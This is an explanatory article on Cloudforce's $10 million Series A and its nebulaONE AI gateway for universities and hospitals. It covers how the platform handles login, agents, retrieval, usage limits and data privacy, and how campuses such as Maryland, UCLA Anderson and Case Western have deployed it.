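# Cloudforce's $10 million Series A and its AI platform for universities and health care

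## Cloudforce before the funding round

In January 2026 Cloudforce, a technology company in National Harbor, Maryland, closed a $10 million Series A round. Owl Ventures, a venture capital firm that specializes in education companies, led the round, and Microsoft's venture fund, M12, took part.

Cloudforce sells nebulaONE, software that universities, hospitals and businesses use to give their people access to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. The software runs in the customer's own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Before releasing nebulaONE, its first product, Cloudforce spent more than a decade as a consultancy, moving other organizations' computer systems onto Microsoft's cloud and maintaining them there.

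### Terms

A Series A is usually a company's first large sale of shares to venture investors, after any smaller "seed" funding. The lead investor negotiates the terms and usually invests the most. M12 is a corporate venture fund, through which Microsoft buys stakes in younger companies. Companies with such funds often do business with the firms they invest in, as Microsoft does with Cloudforce.

NebulaONE is an AI gateway, software that sits between users and several AI models and handles login, model choice, spending limits and usage records. The University of New Mexico is testing the platform and plans to open it to the whole campus in 2027. UNM's *NebulaONE*, a page for staff and students, describes it as "a gateway or AI studio rather than a single chatbot." Users log in once with a university ID and choose among models from several companies. The platform and the data stay inside the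 university's Azure tenant, its separately controlled account and directory in Microsoft's cloud.

Developers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Under consumption pricing, an institution pays for the computing its people use, and tokens are a large part of that bill. The usual alternative is a fixed monthly fee for every person with a login.

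### A consultancy on Microsoft's cloud

Husein Sharaf, the founder and chief executive, grew up in Fairfax, Virginia, and repaired computers part time as a teenager. According to HOT 99.5's *Husein Sharaf, President/CTO, Cloudforce* (2020), a flattering profile on a Washington radio station's website, the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton hired him at 18 without a college degree. He then worked for several years as an independent consultant to commercial and federal clients, including the U.S. Department of Commerce.

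It is unclear when this practice became a company. In a September case study, Microsoft (2025) put the start 13 years earlier, which gives 2012. The business directory Clutch lists 2010. On its page *Secure AI Built for Public Sector and Enterprise*, the reseller Carahsoft credits Cloudforce with 15 years of experience, which suggests about 2011. Sharaf's years of solo consulting may explain the differences.

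Cloudforce began as a systems integrator, a firm that makes other companies' hardware and software work together. It worked only with Microsoft products, specializing in Azure and the office software Microsoft 365. Amazon's cloud was the obvious alternative to Azure, and Sharaf explained his company's choice in a podcast interview, Emagine The Future's *CEO & Founder of Cloudforce, Husein Sharaf, Discusses Entrepreneurship*. Cloudforce stayed with Azure after its consulting years, and nebulaONE runs only on Azure.

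The business was small but growing. WTOP (2022) reported revenue of $4 million for 2020 and named a property company, a builder and a hotel owner among the customers. It also described Sharaf as pursuing commercial work and leaving government contracting to others. Five months later, Meyer (2022) listed NASA and three federal departments among the clients in *National Harbor’s Cloudforce is growing fast*. The two accounts differ, and Meyer was writing for the State of Maryland's business website, where Cloudforce was a partner in the state's marketing campaign, so neither description of the client base is entirely reliable. Meyer put the staff at 50 and growth at 205 percent over three years.

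Sharaf told Meyer in August 2022 that industry's move to the cloud would keep Cloudforce growing "for the next seven to 10 years." His forecast, made three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, did not include artificial intelligence. In May 2023, Cloudforce (2023) was still promoting itself as the top cloud consultancy in the Mid-Atlantic, citing its work for Howard University. As late as March 2024, the note on Sharaf in AllSides' *Maryland's AI And Cyber Renaissance* (2024) described a consultancy that deployed, managed and secured cloud infrastructure.

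### From consultants' hours to a product

A consultancy sells its consultants' time. A consultant who bills 1,500 hours a year at $150 an hour brings in $225,000, and twenty bring in $4.5 million. To double that, the firm has to hire about twenty more people and find enough work for them, so costs rise nearly as fast as revenue. Such a firm can be profitable and pleasant to own, and it can often fund its growth from what clients already owe it.

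Software costs a great deal before the first sale and much less for each sale after that. For example, a product might cost $2 million a year to develop (the figures are again invented). If each customer pays $60,000 and needs $20,000 of installation and support, that leaves $40,000 per customer, so the firm breaks even at 50 customers and earns $6 million at 200. Below 50 it loses money, and somebody has to cover the loss while the sales staff look for customers.

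Venture investors cover such losses in exchange for shares. They expect many of their companies to fail, so each investment needs some chance of growing many times over. A firm that must hire in step with its sales rarely offers that chance, but a product company may if each new customer requires little work. If support in the example cost $50,000 instead of $20,000, the firm would need 200 customers to break even.

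Cloudforce (2025) formally announced nebulaONE on April 16, 2025, but this was more a marketing event than a first release, because customers already had the platform. The Anderson School of Management at the University of California, Los Angeles, was running it in 2024, and Microsoft, in a promotional article, reported a jump in the school's monthly users between December 2024 and January 2025. In the April announcement, Cloudforce called itself a "consultancy, systems integrator, and independent software vendor." It also told universities that they could often start with no up-front investment or commitment. Such an offer makes the first sale easier but delays the seller's income, giving the seller another use for outside capital.

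By October the company was describing itself differently. Cloudforce (2025), announcing a new president, called itself "a global leader in secure AI" and left the word "consultancy" out of its standard closing paragraph. In the same announcement, Sharaf called nebulaONE "our first product" and the leading AI platform for higher education worldwide. The company offered no comparison with competitors to support the second claim.

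Cloudforce continued to do consulting work. When Cloudforce (2025) announced in November that Microsoft had named it Education Partner of the Year, it gave much of the credit to "Forward Deployed Engineers," staff who work with a customer on identity systems, data governance, legal compliance and connections to other software. Microsoft's September case study describes a clinical research organization whose network rules blocked parts of the software. Cloudforce's engineers went through the rules with the customer, wrote exceptions and changed their own code. The installation took five weeks. This work may win customers who would not trust a bare download, but Cloudforce has to do it again for the next customer. How much the work shrinks with each installation matters a good deal to an investor, and Cloudforce has published no figures that would show this.

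### Lee Wang and the Blackboard precedent

In October 2025, Cloudforce hired Lee Wang as president and chief revenue officer, putting him in charge of sales. He had spent much of his career selling software, at first to universities.

Cloudforce's account of Wang's early years is generous. The company wrote that he co-founded CourseInfo at Cornell University and called it the first learning management system (software on which teachers post course materials, quizzes and announcements) for higher education. Gilfus Education Group's *Behind the Chalk* names Dan Cane and Stephen Gilfus as the founders, who started the firm in 1996, and Wang as one of four engineering students who joined soon afterward. Gilfus has an interest in that version, but Cloudforce itself used a looser phrase a month later. Its *Maryland-Based AI Platform Explodes to 3+ Million Students Globally* (2025) describes Wang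 as "an original member of the founding team at Blackboard." The claim that CourseInfo came first is also doubtful, because a competing system, WebCT, dates from the same years.

His later career is better documented. Blackboard grew out of CourseInfo and became one of the best-known suppliers of course software. According to the University of Maryland's *Lee Wang, Co-Founder of Blackboard and Wedding Wire* (2017), he was Blackboard's director of sales and its regional director for Asia Pacific and Latin America. He then ran worldwide sales at Parature, a maker of customer-support software that Microsoft later bought, and in 2006 he co-founded WeddingWire, an online wedding business.

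Blackboard's beginnings resemble what Cloudforce was attempting. Michael Chasen and Matt Pittinsky left the consulting firm KPMG in 1997 and set up Blackboard LLC, which advised on technical standards for online learning. In June 1998 the ten-person company, which had no course system of its own, merged with CourseInfo, a seven-person company whose system was already in use at 15 institutions. Gilfus Education Group puts sales in the first year after the merger at more than $1 million. Blackboard went public in 2004, and in 2011 a group led by the investment firm Providence Equity Partners bought it for $1.64 billion.

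Wang told Cloudforce's public relations staff that he saw the same kind of potential in the company as in early Blackboard, though such praise would be expected from an incoming president. The comparison is also weak in one respect, because Blackboard's consultants acquired their product by joining with a team that already had one, whereas Cloudforce's consultants wrote their own and continued consulting. Wang clearly brought experience of selling software to universities while that market was still forming.

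### Why universities wanted managed access

University staff and students had adopted public chatbots on their own, and administrators had to decide how to respond.

The best figures on staff come from EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, surveyed university employees in autumn 2025 and received 1,960 usable responses. In the previous six months, 94 percent of respondents had used AI tools for work, and 56 percent had used tools that their institution did not provide. Only 54 percent knew of any policy on AI use. Some employees may have been unaware of an existing policy, but 35 percent of the technology professionals knew of none either, and EDUCAUSE concluded that many institutions did not have one. The sample leans heavily toward managers and executives, and only 12 percent are faculty, so the exact percentages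 may not apply to a whole campus.

Free chatbots pose a privacy risk to universities. When a lecturer pastes in a student's essay, or a researcher pastes in notes on a patient, the text goes to an outside company on terms the university never negotiated. The University of Nebraska System warns its employees that many free tools use such conversations by default to train future models. American universities also have legal duties to protect privacy under FERPA, the federal law on student records, and HIPAA, the federal law on medical information.

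Microsoft and Cloudforce both make this argument and profit from it, but buyers have made it too. Danny Attias, the chief digital and information officer of London Business School, called security and privacy "non-negotiables" in *London Business School Becomes First UK Business School to Provide AI*. The concern extended beyond Cloudforce's customers. The University of Chicago hired a different supplier, Royal Cyber, after people on campus began using outside AI tools without oversight, according to a Microsoft employee who posts as JillArmourMicrosoft (2025), in *Partner Case Study*.

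But privacy alone does not require a gateway. Nebraska addressed it by offering enterprise tools, including ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's edition for universities. The case for a gateway is stronger where people want several models and the university wants one set of controls over all of them. Evidence that people want several models is mixed. A California State University survey of its own campuses found that the typical respondent used three AI tools, but ChatGPT was the only one that large majorities of students, faculty and staff all used. A university could read that result as a reason to buy only ChatGPT.

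Unequal access was the other worry. Students who can pay for a subscription get stronger models and higher limits than those who cannot, and the University of New Mexico lists equal access "regardless of ability to pay" as its first reason for adopting nebulaONE. In Britain, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* and found that 95 percent used AI in some way. Among students from households in the higher social grades, 59 percent used it to generate text, against 51 percent in the lower grades. Stephenson and Armstrong observe that price cannot fully explain the gap, because ChatGPT has a free version. Only 17 percent of students said that the expense of the tools made them less likely to use AI, and 18 percent said the same of weak data protection. By contrast, 42 percent feared being accused of cheating, and no gateway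 can remove that fear unless the university also makes clear what it allows.

Universities were nonetheless moving toward supplying the tools themselves. The share of British students who said their institution provided generative AI rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025 and 38 percent in 2026, while half thought it should. Some of those students may have meant only that they were free to use the public ChatGPT, or that Microsoft's Copilot came with the office software, so the share whose universities deliberately bought AI tools is probably lower.

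Sharaf extended the argument about fairness in Cloudforce's November 2025 publicity, saying that students at Maryland's community colleges now had the same models and tools as graduates of London Business School. The list of models may be the same, but nebulaONE lets administrators set a strict limit on each person's use, and a college with little money has good reason to set it low.

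## How the nebulaONE platform works

Many universities rename nebulaONE. The University of Maryland calls it TerpAI, the University of Texas at Austin calls it UT Spark, and George Mason University calls it PatriotAI. It looks much like ChatGPT to a student, with a text box, a list of past conversations and a button for attaching files. Most of what the university pays for happens before and after the model writes its answer.

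### From login to usage record

Users log in with their university accounts. According to UT Austin's *Getting Started with UT Spark*, they click a Microsoft sign-in button, enter their usual password on the campus login page and sometimes have to pass a second check with the security service Duo. They must then accept the university's guidelines, and must do so again in each new session.

The login also determines what each person can open. According to the University of Maryland's *TerpAI Release Notes* (2025), nebulaONE reads the groups in Entra, Microsoft's user directory, so an administrator can offer one agent to the whole campus and another only to, say, the registrar's staff.

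On nebulaONE, an agent is a model that someone has set up with instructions for a particular task, and often with documents or tools. Everyone at Maryland starts with a general chatbot that has no documents. To switch agents, a user has to start a new chat. Older support pages use the term "GPT System," which Cloudforce replaced with "agent" in January 2025.

The platform counts each person's use. Someone who has reached the day's limit on an agent must wait or pick another. Otherwise, nebulaONE sends the question to the model with the agent's instructions and some of the earlier conversation. Requests for OpenAI's models go to copies that Microsoft runs in its data centers, which the university reaches through its Azure account. Microsoft keeps these copies separate from ChatGPT and does not pass the prompts to OpenAI. Microsoft's filters check the question and the answer for harmful content,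 and nebulaONE then displays the answer.

Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning they do not store questions or answers, so nebulaONE has to save conversations elsewhere. UT Austin's *UT Spark* stores them in an encrypted database, according to its FAQ page. Other users cannot see a conversation unless its owner exports and shares it.

Administrators also get usage records. In January 2025, Cloudforce added an export of token counts, labeled "Chargeback," which a central IT office can use to bill departments for their share. In February, it added details of specific users to the audit logs, and in March it removed users' prompts from those logs.

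### Answering from documents

A general model is trained on a large amount of public text but none of a university's internal files, and it lacks information from after its training data ends. *TerpAI*, a University of Maryland support article, uses the academic calendar to show how documents can supply missing information.

In the first example, the user asks the default chatbot a vague question about upcoming holidays. It lists American holidays for the rest of 2024, including Halloween and New Year's Eve, and notes that dates may vary by state. The list is accurate but little help to a student who wants to know when classes stop. In the second example, staff have uploaded Maryland's calendar documents and connected them to an agent. When asked for the 2024–2025 semester calendar, the agent says that classes begin on August 26, the Thanksgiving recess runs from November 27 to December 1,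 and final exams run from December 11 to 17.

The second agent uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant passages in chosen documents and giving them to the model with the question. For a student who asks when spring break begins, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Beforehand, a staff member uploads the calendar to a file library, a collection of documents that agents can use.
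2. The software extracts the text and cuts it into short passages, or chunks.
3. It builds an index of the chunks. The index may record the words in each one. It may also hold a vector for each, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
4. When the student asks the question, the platform searches the index and picks out the passages that match best. One of them should contain the line giving spring break as March 16 to 23.
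5. The platform adds those passages to the prompt, next to the student's question and the agent's instructions.
6. The model writes an answer from the longer prompt. If the agent's manager allows it, the answer carries a footnote that the student can click to download the source.

Microsoft describes chunking and indexing for its own search service, Azure AI Search. The general method is standard, but it is unclear how closely nebulaONE follows Microsoft's design.

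The documents do not change the model. Cloudforce's customer handout *Personal Agents in nebulaONE* (2025) states that agents "never adapt or 'learn' on their own." Someone therefore has to replace the calendar every year, or the agent will keep answering from the old one.

Maryland's two examples work as a demonstration, but they aren't a fair comparison because the two agents got different questions. The first question is vague, while the second names the university and the academic year. Even with retrieval, an agent can make mistakes when it writes its answer. The agent's answer, as printed in the article, lists classes that begin on January 2 under the fall semester. Either the model dropped a heading for the winter term or someone lost it in copying.

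The search can also fail by returning the wrong passages or too many. George Mason warns its staff that too much material can weaken the answers and even freeze the model, and it recommends limiting sources to 10 pages. UT Austin limits a personal agent to 20 files and 50 pages in total, so a long course handbook would not fit. File libraries managed by administrators can be much larger, and in its release notes Maryland mentions some with more than 200 files.

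### Building an agent without code

Users make a simple agent mostly by filling in a form. In George Mason University's *How to Create a Personal Agent*, the user clicks "Create," types a name and then sees a page with default instructions, which they can edit in ordinary English. They can also upload files, point the agent at a website, and switch on internet search or image creation if the university allows them. Before saving, they can try out questions in a preview on the right of the page.

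The maximum response length is set in tokens and defaults to 4,096, or very roughly 3,000 English words. The "Creativity" setting controls how randomly the agent chooses each word. At "None," according to the guide, the same prompt always produces the same response. At "High," the agent may produce unusual phrasing and new ideas, with more risk of speculation. An agent that answers questions about fees should presumably use a low setting.

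Universities distinguish personal agents from official ones, which serve a department or the whole campus. At UT Austin, faculty and staff can build official agents with their unit's approval, using a larger set of tools. The toolkit guide for the university's platform, *UT Spark*, explains how to attach a file library and write a short note on when the agent should consult it, such as only when a user asks about a certain subject. An agent can also transfer a user to another agent, or ask that agent a question and relay the reply. The UT Spark team reviews each finished agent before releasing it to its intended users.

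Much of the guide's advice comes from trial and error. One setting is labeled "Reduce Hallucinations" (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact), but the Texas staff have found that agents "tend to perform far better without this setting enabled." They also advise builders to keep website searches below five pages because larger searches make the agent less efficient.

Cloudforce's handout suggests several uses, including an organic chemistry tutor that draws on a textbook, a database of molecules and the student's handwritten notes. The company writes that such a tutor "improves retention and performance in essential courses" but offers no results from a class that used one.

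Newer versions can also query live databases. *Establish a Fabric Connection* (Harding, 2026) describes how nebulaONE connects to Fabric, Microsoft's data analysis service. In its hospital example, one agent can combine results from separate sources for nurses, security staff and operating theatres in a single reply. The agent can retrieve only data that the user has permission to see. If a manager may read the records of only one ward, Fabric returns only those rows, and it can also leave out a column such as Social Security numbers. A file library offers less precise control, since everyone who can use the agent draws on the same files.

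This also means the hospital has to get the permissions right in Fabric first. Harding advises administrators to concentrate their security work there. An employee with too much access to the database would also have too much access through the agent, and could find things more easily.

### How the daily limits work

Each answer costs the university money, and without limits a few people could use most of the shared service. The University of Maryland limits each person to about 750,000 words a day, according to its service page, also titled *TerpAI*. The count resets at 7 p.m. The limit is probably set at a million tokens, since a token is commonly estimated at three quarters of an English word.

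That allowance is generous for ordinary use. The University of Maryland equates it to about 800 questions with their answers, 2,000 pages of PDF or 100,000 spreadsheet rows. An earlier university catalog entry gave a limit of 40,000 words, so the allowance has grown almost nineteenfold. Use was still modest in September 2025, when The Diamondback's *UMD TerpAI updates aim to boost campus adoption* (2025) reported that at least 3,600 students, or 9 percent, had tried the service.

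A student who reopens an old conversation and types one new line uses up more of the limit than that line alone would. The model doesn't keep earlier messages, so the platform has to send earlier parts of the conversation again each time, and the model has to process them again.

In a conversation of 20 exchanges, each 800 words long, the student sees 16,000 words. If the platform sent the whole conversation every time, the model would process 168,000 words, more than a fifth of the daily limit. According to Maryland's support article, which dates from the GPT-4o era, the chatbot's memory holds at most two exchanges. With two earlier exchanges in each request, the total would be about 46,000 words. Maryland's estimate of 800 questions a day assumes 800 words for each question and answer together, which allows little for repeated text, so a user who has long conversations would reach the limit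 sooner.

The limit also seems to apply to each agent separately. TerpAI's warning message gives the percentage used "for this GPT System," and Maryland tells people who run out that they may switch to another agent. A user could apparently go through more than 750,000 words in a day by switching agents. Maryland directs such "power users" to its AI staff, who can suggest other services.

UT Austin's toolkit has one quota for each user and another for an agent's total output across all users. The total quota protects the budget better, but if a department sets it without a per-user limit, a few heavy users could use it up and lock everyone else out of the agent.

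### Where the data goes

Cloudforce says in its Microsoft marketplace listing that nebulaONE works "exclusively within your Microsoft Azure tenant" and "without ever exposing your proprietary data to the public Internet." This is close to true for a plain conversation with an OpenAI model on Azure, but it is too strong as a description of the whole product.

Web search is the clearest exception. Maryland warns TerpAI users that any query using internet search allows data to leave the university's tenant for another company's Azure tenant. The privacy guide for UT Austin's *UT Spark* similarly warns that all or part of a prompt may go to an outside search engine, and it advises people with confidential or unpublished material to avoid agents that have search switched on. In March 2025, Cloudforce added on-screen warnings for cases in which data may leave the tenant.

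The warning does not identify the other company. In August 2025, Maryland's release notes listed a "Cloudforce Bing Search API" (an API lets one program call another). The name suggests that searches may pass through Cloudforce's own account, but the notes do not confirm this. The terms that apply to the search engine are also uncertain. UT Austin tells users that Brave and Bing neither store nor share their searches. In its product terms, however, Microsoft excludes one such service, Grounding with Bing Search, from the contract that governs how it handles customers' data. It adds that data sent to that service will leave the customer's "compliance and Geo boundary." It is unclear whether TerpAI or UT Spark uses that service.

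The choice of models, one of the platform's main attractions, creates a second exception. In March 2025 nebulaONE added a connection to Anthropic's Claude models that required a key from Anthropic. A request made with such a key would normally go to Anthropic, not to a model on Azure. Universities can also buy Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's catalog of AI models, but that may make little difference. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic runs those models on infrastructure it manages and is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. UNM lists Claude among its models and also promises that data will stay inside its tenant, so it would need to explain how that promise applies to Claude.

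A third route is a switch in UT Austin's toolkit that lets anonymous users reach an agent over the open internet. If the agent has a file library, it could presumably answer them from those files. UT Austin forbids its staff to use the switch under any circumstances.

None of this is a breach, and a university can turn off search, leave out Claude and keep its agents private. But this means privacy depends on how each university sets up the software, which a buyer might not realize from Cloudforce's listing.

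### Training, storage and the law

Universities and suppliers tend to promise three things together: that nobody will train a model on the data, that the data will stay in the university's tenant, and that the service will comply with the law. A service can keep one of these promises while breaking another.

The promise about training is the best supported. Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models on Azure prohibit using customers' prompts or answers to train general models without permission. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* gives similar terms for many models from other developers, if Microsoft hosts them. UT Austin extends the promise to every model in UT Spark.

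Even with a ban on training, people may read some conversations. Microsoft monitors its hosted models for abuse, and an authorized employee can read a prompt that the automated system flags as suspicious, unless the customer has obtained an exemption from human review. This will affect few conversations, but researchers who study violence or extremism might reasonably ask whether their university has the exemption.

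Microsoft may process a university's data outside the region where it is stored. If the university chooses a "Global" deployment, Azure may process a prompt in any region that offers the model, but stored data stays in the region the university picked.

Because conversations are stored in the university's own account, its database administrators can access them, and a public university may have to produce them in a lawsuit or in response to a public records request. UT Austin's beginner's guide says "Delete" permanently removes a chat, but its privacy guide says the platform redacts deleted chats without fully deleting them and stores files separately. The privacy guide is more specific and probably more reliable.

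Microsoft claims only that a private Azure system makes it "easier" to comply with FERPA, HIPAA and GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. All three laws place duties on organizations, so compliance requires work from people as well as suitable software.

FERPA gives university students the right to see their education records and to ask for corrections. It generally requires written consent before a university discloses records that identify a student. It makes an exception for contractors doing work that the university's employees would otherwise do, but the university must keep direct control over how the contractor uses the records. NebulaONE can restrict an agent to the advising office, but the university has to negotiate that control, decide which records advisers and other employees have a legitimate reason to see, and reply when a student asks for a copy.

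HIPAA applies to health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital must sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with a supplier before the supplier can handle patient data. The hospital must also assess its own security risks, train its staff and notify patients after a breach. It must limit most uses of patient data to what the task needs. Maryland's release notes mention a "HIPAA Mode" in nebulaONE without explaining it, but no setting can replace the contract or the training.

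GDPR matters less to American campuses, but London Business School is subject to the nearly identical British version. An organization needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and must tell people about it. It must also have a contract with every processor and assess high-risk uses in writing before they begin. People can ask for a copy of their data or, in many cases, ask to have it erased. A platform that only redacts deleted chats could make an erasure request harder to satisfy, depending on what remains and why the organization keeps it.

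### Maryland's data levels

Universities turn these duties into rules that employees can easily follow, usually by grading data by how much harm a leak would cause. The University of Maryland's *UMD Data Classification Standard* has four levels, and the university's catalog of approved tools, *The AI portfolio*, lists the highest level that each tool may handle.

| Level at Maryland | Examples of data | AI tools with this as their highest level |
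|---|---|---|
| 1, Low | Published data, educational content | None |
| 2, Moderate | University ID numbers, most student and personnel records | TerpAI, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google Gemini |
| 3, High | Social Security numbers, disciplinary files, student mental health records outside HIPAA | ChatGPT Edu, Claude Enterprise |
| 4, Restricted | HIPAA data, payment card data, export-controlled information | None without further review |

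Maryland thus allows more sensitive data in ChatGPT Edu and Claude Enterprise than in TerpAI. This is awkward for Cloudforce's sales argument, since TerpAI runs in the university's own tenant and the other two are outside companies' services. A separate university security standard defines "sensitive information" as anything in the top two levels, so TerpAI is not approved for any data the university calls sensitive.

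The catalog does not give a reason. It may be partly web search, or that TerpAI is open to the whole campus while ChatGPT Edu requires a licensed seat. The university also may not have put TerpAI through the review for Level 3. Before Maryland approves a tool, separate teams examine its security, handling of private data and accessibility to people with disabilities. The ranking could change, since Maryland's earlier catalog entry cleared TerpAI only for Level 1.

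The University of Maryland requires any safeguards set by law or contract, whatever the data's level. For example, the data-level rules allow an adviser to put ordinary student records into TerpAI, but FERPA still governs what the adviser does with them.

Data classification levels are specific to the campus that assigned them. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMB Data Classification Policy* (2015) uses three levels, from 0 to 2, with medical records and Social Security numbers in Level 2, the most sensitive. A tool cleared for Level 2 data in Baltimore could therefore hold data that the College Park campus, the home of TerpAI, would place in Level 3 or 4.

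UT Austin has been less definite about the same software. Its platform page for UT Spark says "controlled" data is generally safe with the OpenAI models, but that the university's security office has not yet added UT Spark to its official guide to cloud services. According to the page, staff should consult that office before entering health data covered by HIPAA or student records covered by FERPA.

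## Universities and medical researchers using the platform by the end of 2025

In November 2025, Cloudforce announced that more than 85 universities, school systems and academic medical centers were using nebulaONE, and that it gave "millions" of people private access to AI. Two months earlier, Microsoft had reported more than 40 new university customers for OpenAI's models on Azure. The counts may both be right, since Microsoft's covers only universities new to the service. Neither count came with a list of names, but several universities have described their own deployments, which give a better idea of what a customer in these totals might be.

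### UCLA Anderson's chatbots

UCLA's business school began working with Cloudforce in early 2024, according to a sponsored page on Study International. Howard Miller, the school's chief information officer, wanted "quick wins" that would interest the faculty in AI. The school's leaders were uneasy about public AI services.

They started with a chatbot for MBA students working on their capstone, the large project near the end of the degree. Miller describes the chatbot as a refresher on all the course material. For example, a student who had studied finance a year earlier could ask it to go over how to value a company. The school had it running in about two months.

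Cloudforce then trained UCLA Anderson's staff to build chatbots themselves. The staff made one that helps students register for classes and another that comments on essays. They were also planning an agent to handle administrative work for the career coaches, who serve 40,000 alumni. The school started with tools for specific tasks, while most later customers started with a general chatbot for the whole campus.

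Microsoft reports that the school's monthly active users rose 485 percent from December 2024 to January 2025. A monthly active user is normally someone who used the service at least once that month, so nearly six times as many people used it in January as in December. Microsoft doesn't give the starting number. An increase from 20 chatbot users to 117 might be one class trying something new, while an increase from 500 to 2,925 would mean the platform had become part of the school's routine.

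Comparing December with January also makes the increase look larger, because students finish their exams and go home in December and start new classes in January. Use could have jumped between those months even if it was no higher in January than in November. Comparing January with November, or with the following January, would have been more informative.

### Case Western Reserve and Google

Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland opened its version, CWRU AI, in October 2024. According to the university's *University launches CWRU AI portal* (2024), users could choose between two OpenAI models, ask questions about their own files and save prompts. The service was free, with daily limits. The university later added models from Meta and DeepSeek, and departments could ask for a chatbot connected to their own documents, sometimes at extra cost.

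Case Western Reserve University also adopted Google's Gemini, giving it to a test group in February 2025 and to the whole campus in April, six months after opening CWRU AI. Tron Compton-Engle, an assistant vice president in charge of technology support, explained the decision in EdTech Magazine's *Case Western Reserve University Deploys Google Gemini* (2026). He said his team had wanted a tool they could use without worrying that campus data would be used to train a model.

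But CWRU AI had come with that assurance from the start, so privacy cannot be the whole explanation. It probably helped that the basic version of Gemini cost the university nothing extra once its Google contract covered it. The university also bought more capable Gemini licenses for faculty and staff.

Much of the training then centered on Google's products. Case Western Reserve University and Google held a half-day conference in December 2025 that drew 500 people, and they run monthly online sessions where anyone can ask for help. In *Google, University Technology to hold series of Gemini Enterprise trainings*, the university announced sessions for September 1 and 3, 2026, ahead of a wider campus release of Gemini Enterprise. That product can search Google and Microsoft office files together and automate routine tasks, so it overlaps with much of what Cloudforce sells.

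By November 2026, Case Western Reserve University was presenting Gemini Enterprise as its main AI platform. CWRU AI came fifth in a list of additional tools, after three Google products and Microsoft Copilot. It was still useful because it offered Claude and OpenAI's models without a paid license. Case Western had remained a customer while mostly promoting a competitor's product. Counting customers would not distinguish Case Western from a campus where nebulaONE was the only AI tool.

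### Two chatbots at Cal State Fullerton

California State University, Fullerton, calls its version TitanGPT. Amir Dabirian, the provost, opened it to all students, faculty and staff in January 2025 with a short notice, *AA-IT*. At that point it was OpenAI's GPT-4o behind a campus login. The university's information page, *TitanGPT*, suggests using the service to draft emails, write code and brainstorm. The training consists of a guide and a short video on logging in, plus some LinkedIn courses on writing prompts. The university was also considering an agent for its IT help desk, according to Microsoft.

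The Cal State system has also arranged ChatGPT Edu for all its students and employees, so people at Fullerton have two official chatbots that can run OpenAI's models. According to the university's *TitanGPT & ChatGPT EDU Comparison Table*, TitanGPT had some information about Fullerton and allowed unlimited use of GPT-4o, while ChatGPT Edu allowed ten GPT-4o messages every five hours. But ChatGPT Edu had the interface that many students already knew, including Canvas, for editing a document alongside the chat, and Projects, for keeping related chats together.

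A student with thirty questions the night before an exam would have done better with TitanGPT, but a student revising a long essay might have preferred ChatGPT. Cal State Fullerton still offered both in mid-2026, and TitanGPT was by then running on GPT-5.2. The university has not said how many people use TitanGPT, so it is unclear whether TitanGPT's higher limit kept students from switching to ChatGPT.

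### TerpAI's first nine months at Maryland

The University of Maryland also opened TerpAI to everyone on campus in January 2025, according to Maryland Today's *UMD-Owned Generative AI Tool Launched; Guidelines for AI Use Issued*. University president Darryll Pines told The Diamondback, the student newspaper, that TerpAI differed from other chatbots because its data came from the university. That was misleading about the chatbot most people would open first. The university tells users that TerpAI "is not trained on UMD-specific data" and has no special insight into campus questions. Pines may have been thinking of agents with university documents attached.

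The launch email also told students to assume they could not use AI on an assignment unless told otherwise. The university treats unauthorized use much like plagiarism. A cautious student might well have decided not to ask a university-owned chatbot about coursework.

In September, The Diamondback reported that at least 3,600 students, about 9 percent of the student body, had used TerpAI. This is the most useful figure for any of the campus deployments because it gives both the number of users and their share of those eligible. However, it includes anyone who asked one question in February and never used TerpAI again. Many faculty and staff had also used it, but the newspaper didn't say how many.

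Most of Maryland's students probably already had a chatbot they liked. TerpAI was still running GPT-4o, released in 2024, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. Low interest in AI is a less likely explanation for the result, since nearly all the British undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's poll used AI, and Maryland's students are unlikely to be so different that only a tenth of them wanted a chatbot.

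Some students may not have known about TerpAI either. The university had been offering the free chatbot for nine months when Jason Lima, a sophomore in computer engineering, told The Diamondback that $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus was "kind of expensive" and that a free version for university students would "be really nice."

Axel Persaud, an assistant vice president in the university's IT division, hoped an update at the end of September would attract more people. The update was to add GPT-5 and access to more than 11,000 other models, which Persaud's division planned to sort into categories such as creative writing.

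Other students objected for reasons that new models would not address. Madison Van Dyke, a senior in government and politics, said she despised AI and that its environmental consequences outweighed any benefits. Nicolas Recio, a senior in economics, accepted it as a learning tool that could "even the playing field" but thought the university had more important things to spend its resources on. The 9 percent figure gives some support to his objection, which is partly about value for money.

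Jim Purtilo, an associate professor of computer science, tried to use the platform for teaching. Students in his capstone course spend a semester building software for real businesses and organizations, and must find out what those customers need. With help from the IT division, Purtilo spent part of spring 2025 building chatbots to play customers, so that students could practice before interviewing the real ones.

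One of Purtilo's chatbots did not work properly on TerpAI, so he had to use ChatGPT instead. The newspaper did not explain what went wrong. One failure is poor evidence about the platform as a whole, but Purtilo is a software specialist and had help from the university's technical staff. A history lecturer working alone might have given up. Purtilo still planned to try his new chatbots with students that fall, so there were no classroom results to report in September.

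### London Business School and other British customers

UCLA Anderson introduced Danny Attias, then London Business School's chief digital and information officer, to Cloudforce in December 2024. The London school was already testing ChatGPT Edu. Some of its staff wanted a wider choice of models and more control, according to Cloudforce's June 2025 announcement, *London Business School Becomes First UK Business School to Provide AI*. The school went from a pilot to full deployment in two weeks, and Microsoft says the deployment covers 6,000 students, faculty and researchers.

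Two weeks is fast for a university, but nebulaONE uses the school's existing Azure account and logins, so opening it to 6,000 people takes little more technical work than opening it to 60. Persuading 6,000 people to use it is much harder, and the announcement gives no figures on how many do. It mentions a "Promptathon" in April, where staff practiced writing prompts and building agents, and describes the first session as oversubscribed without giving the number of places.

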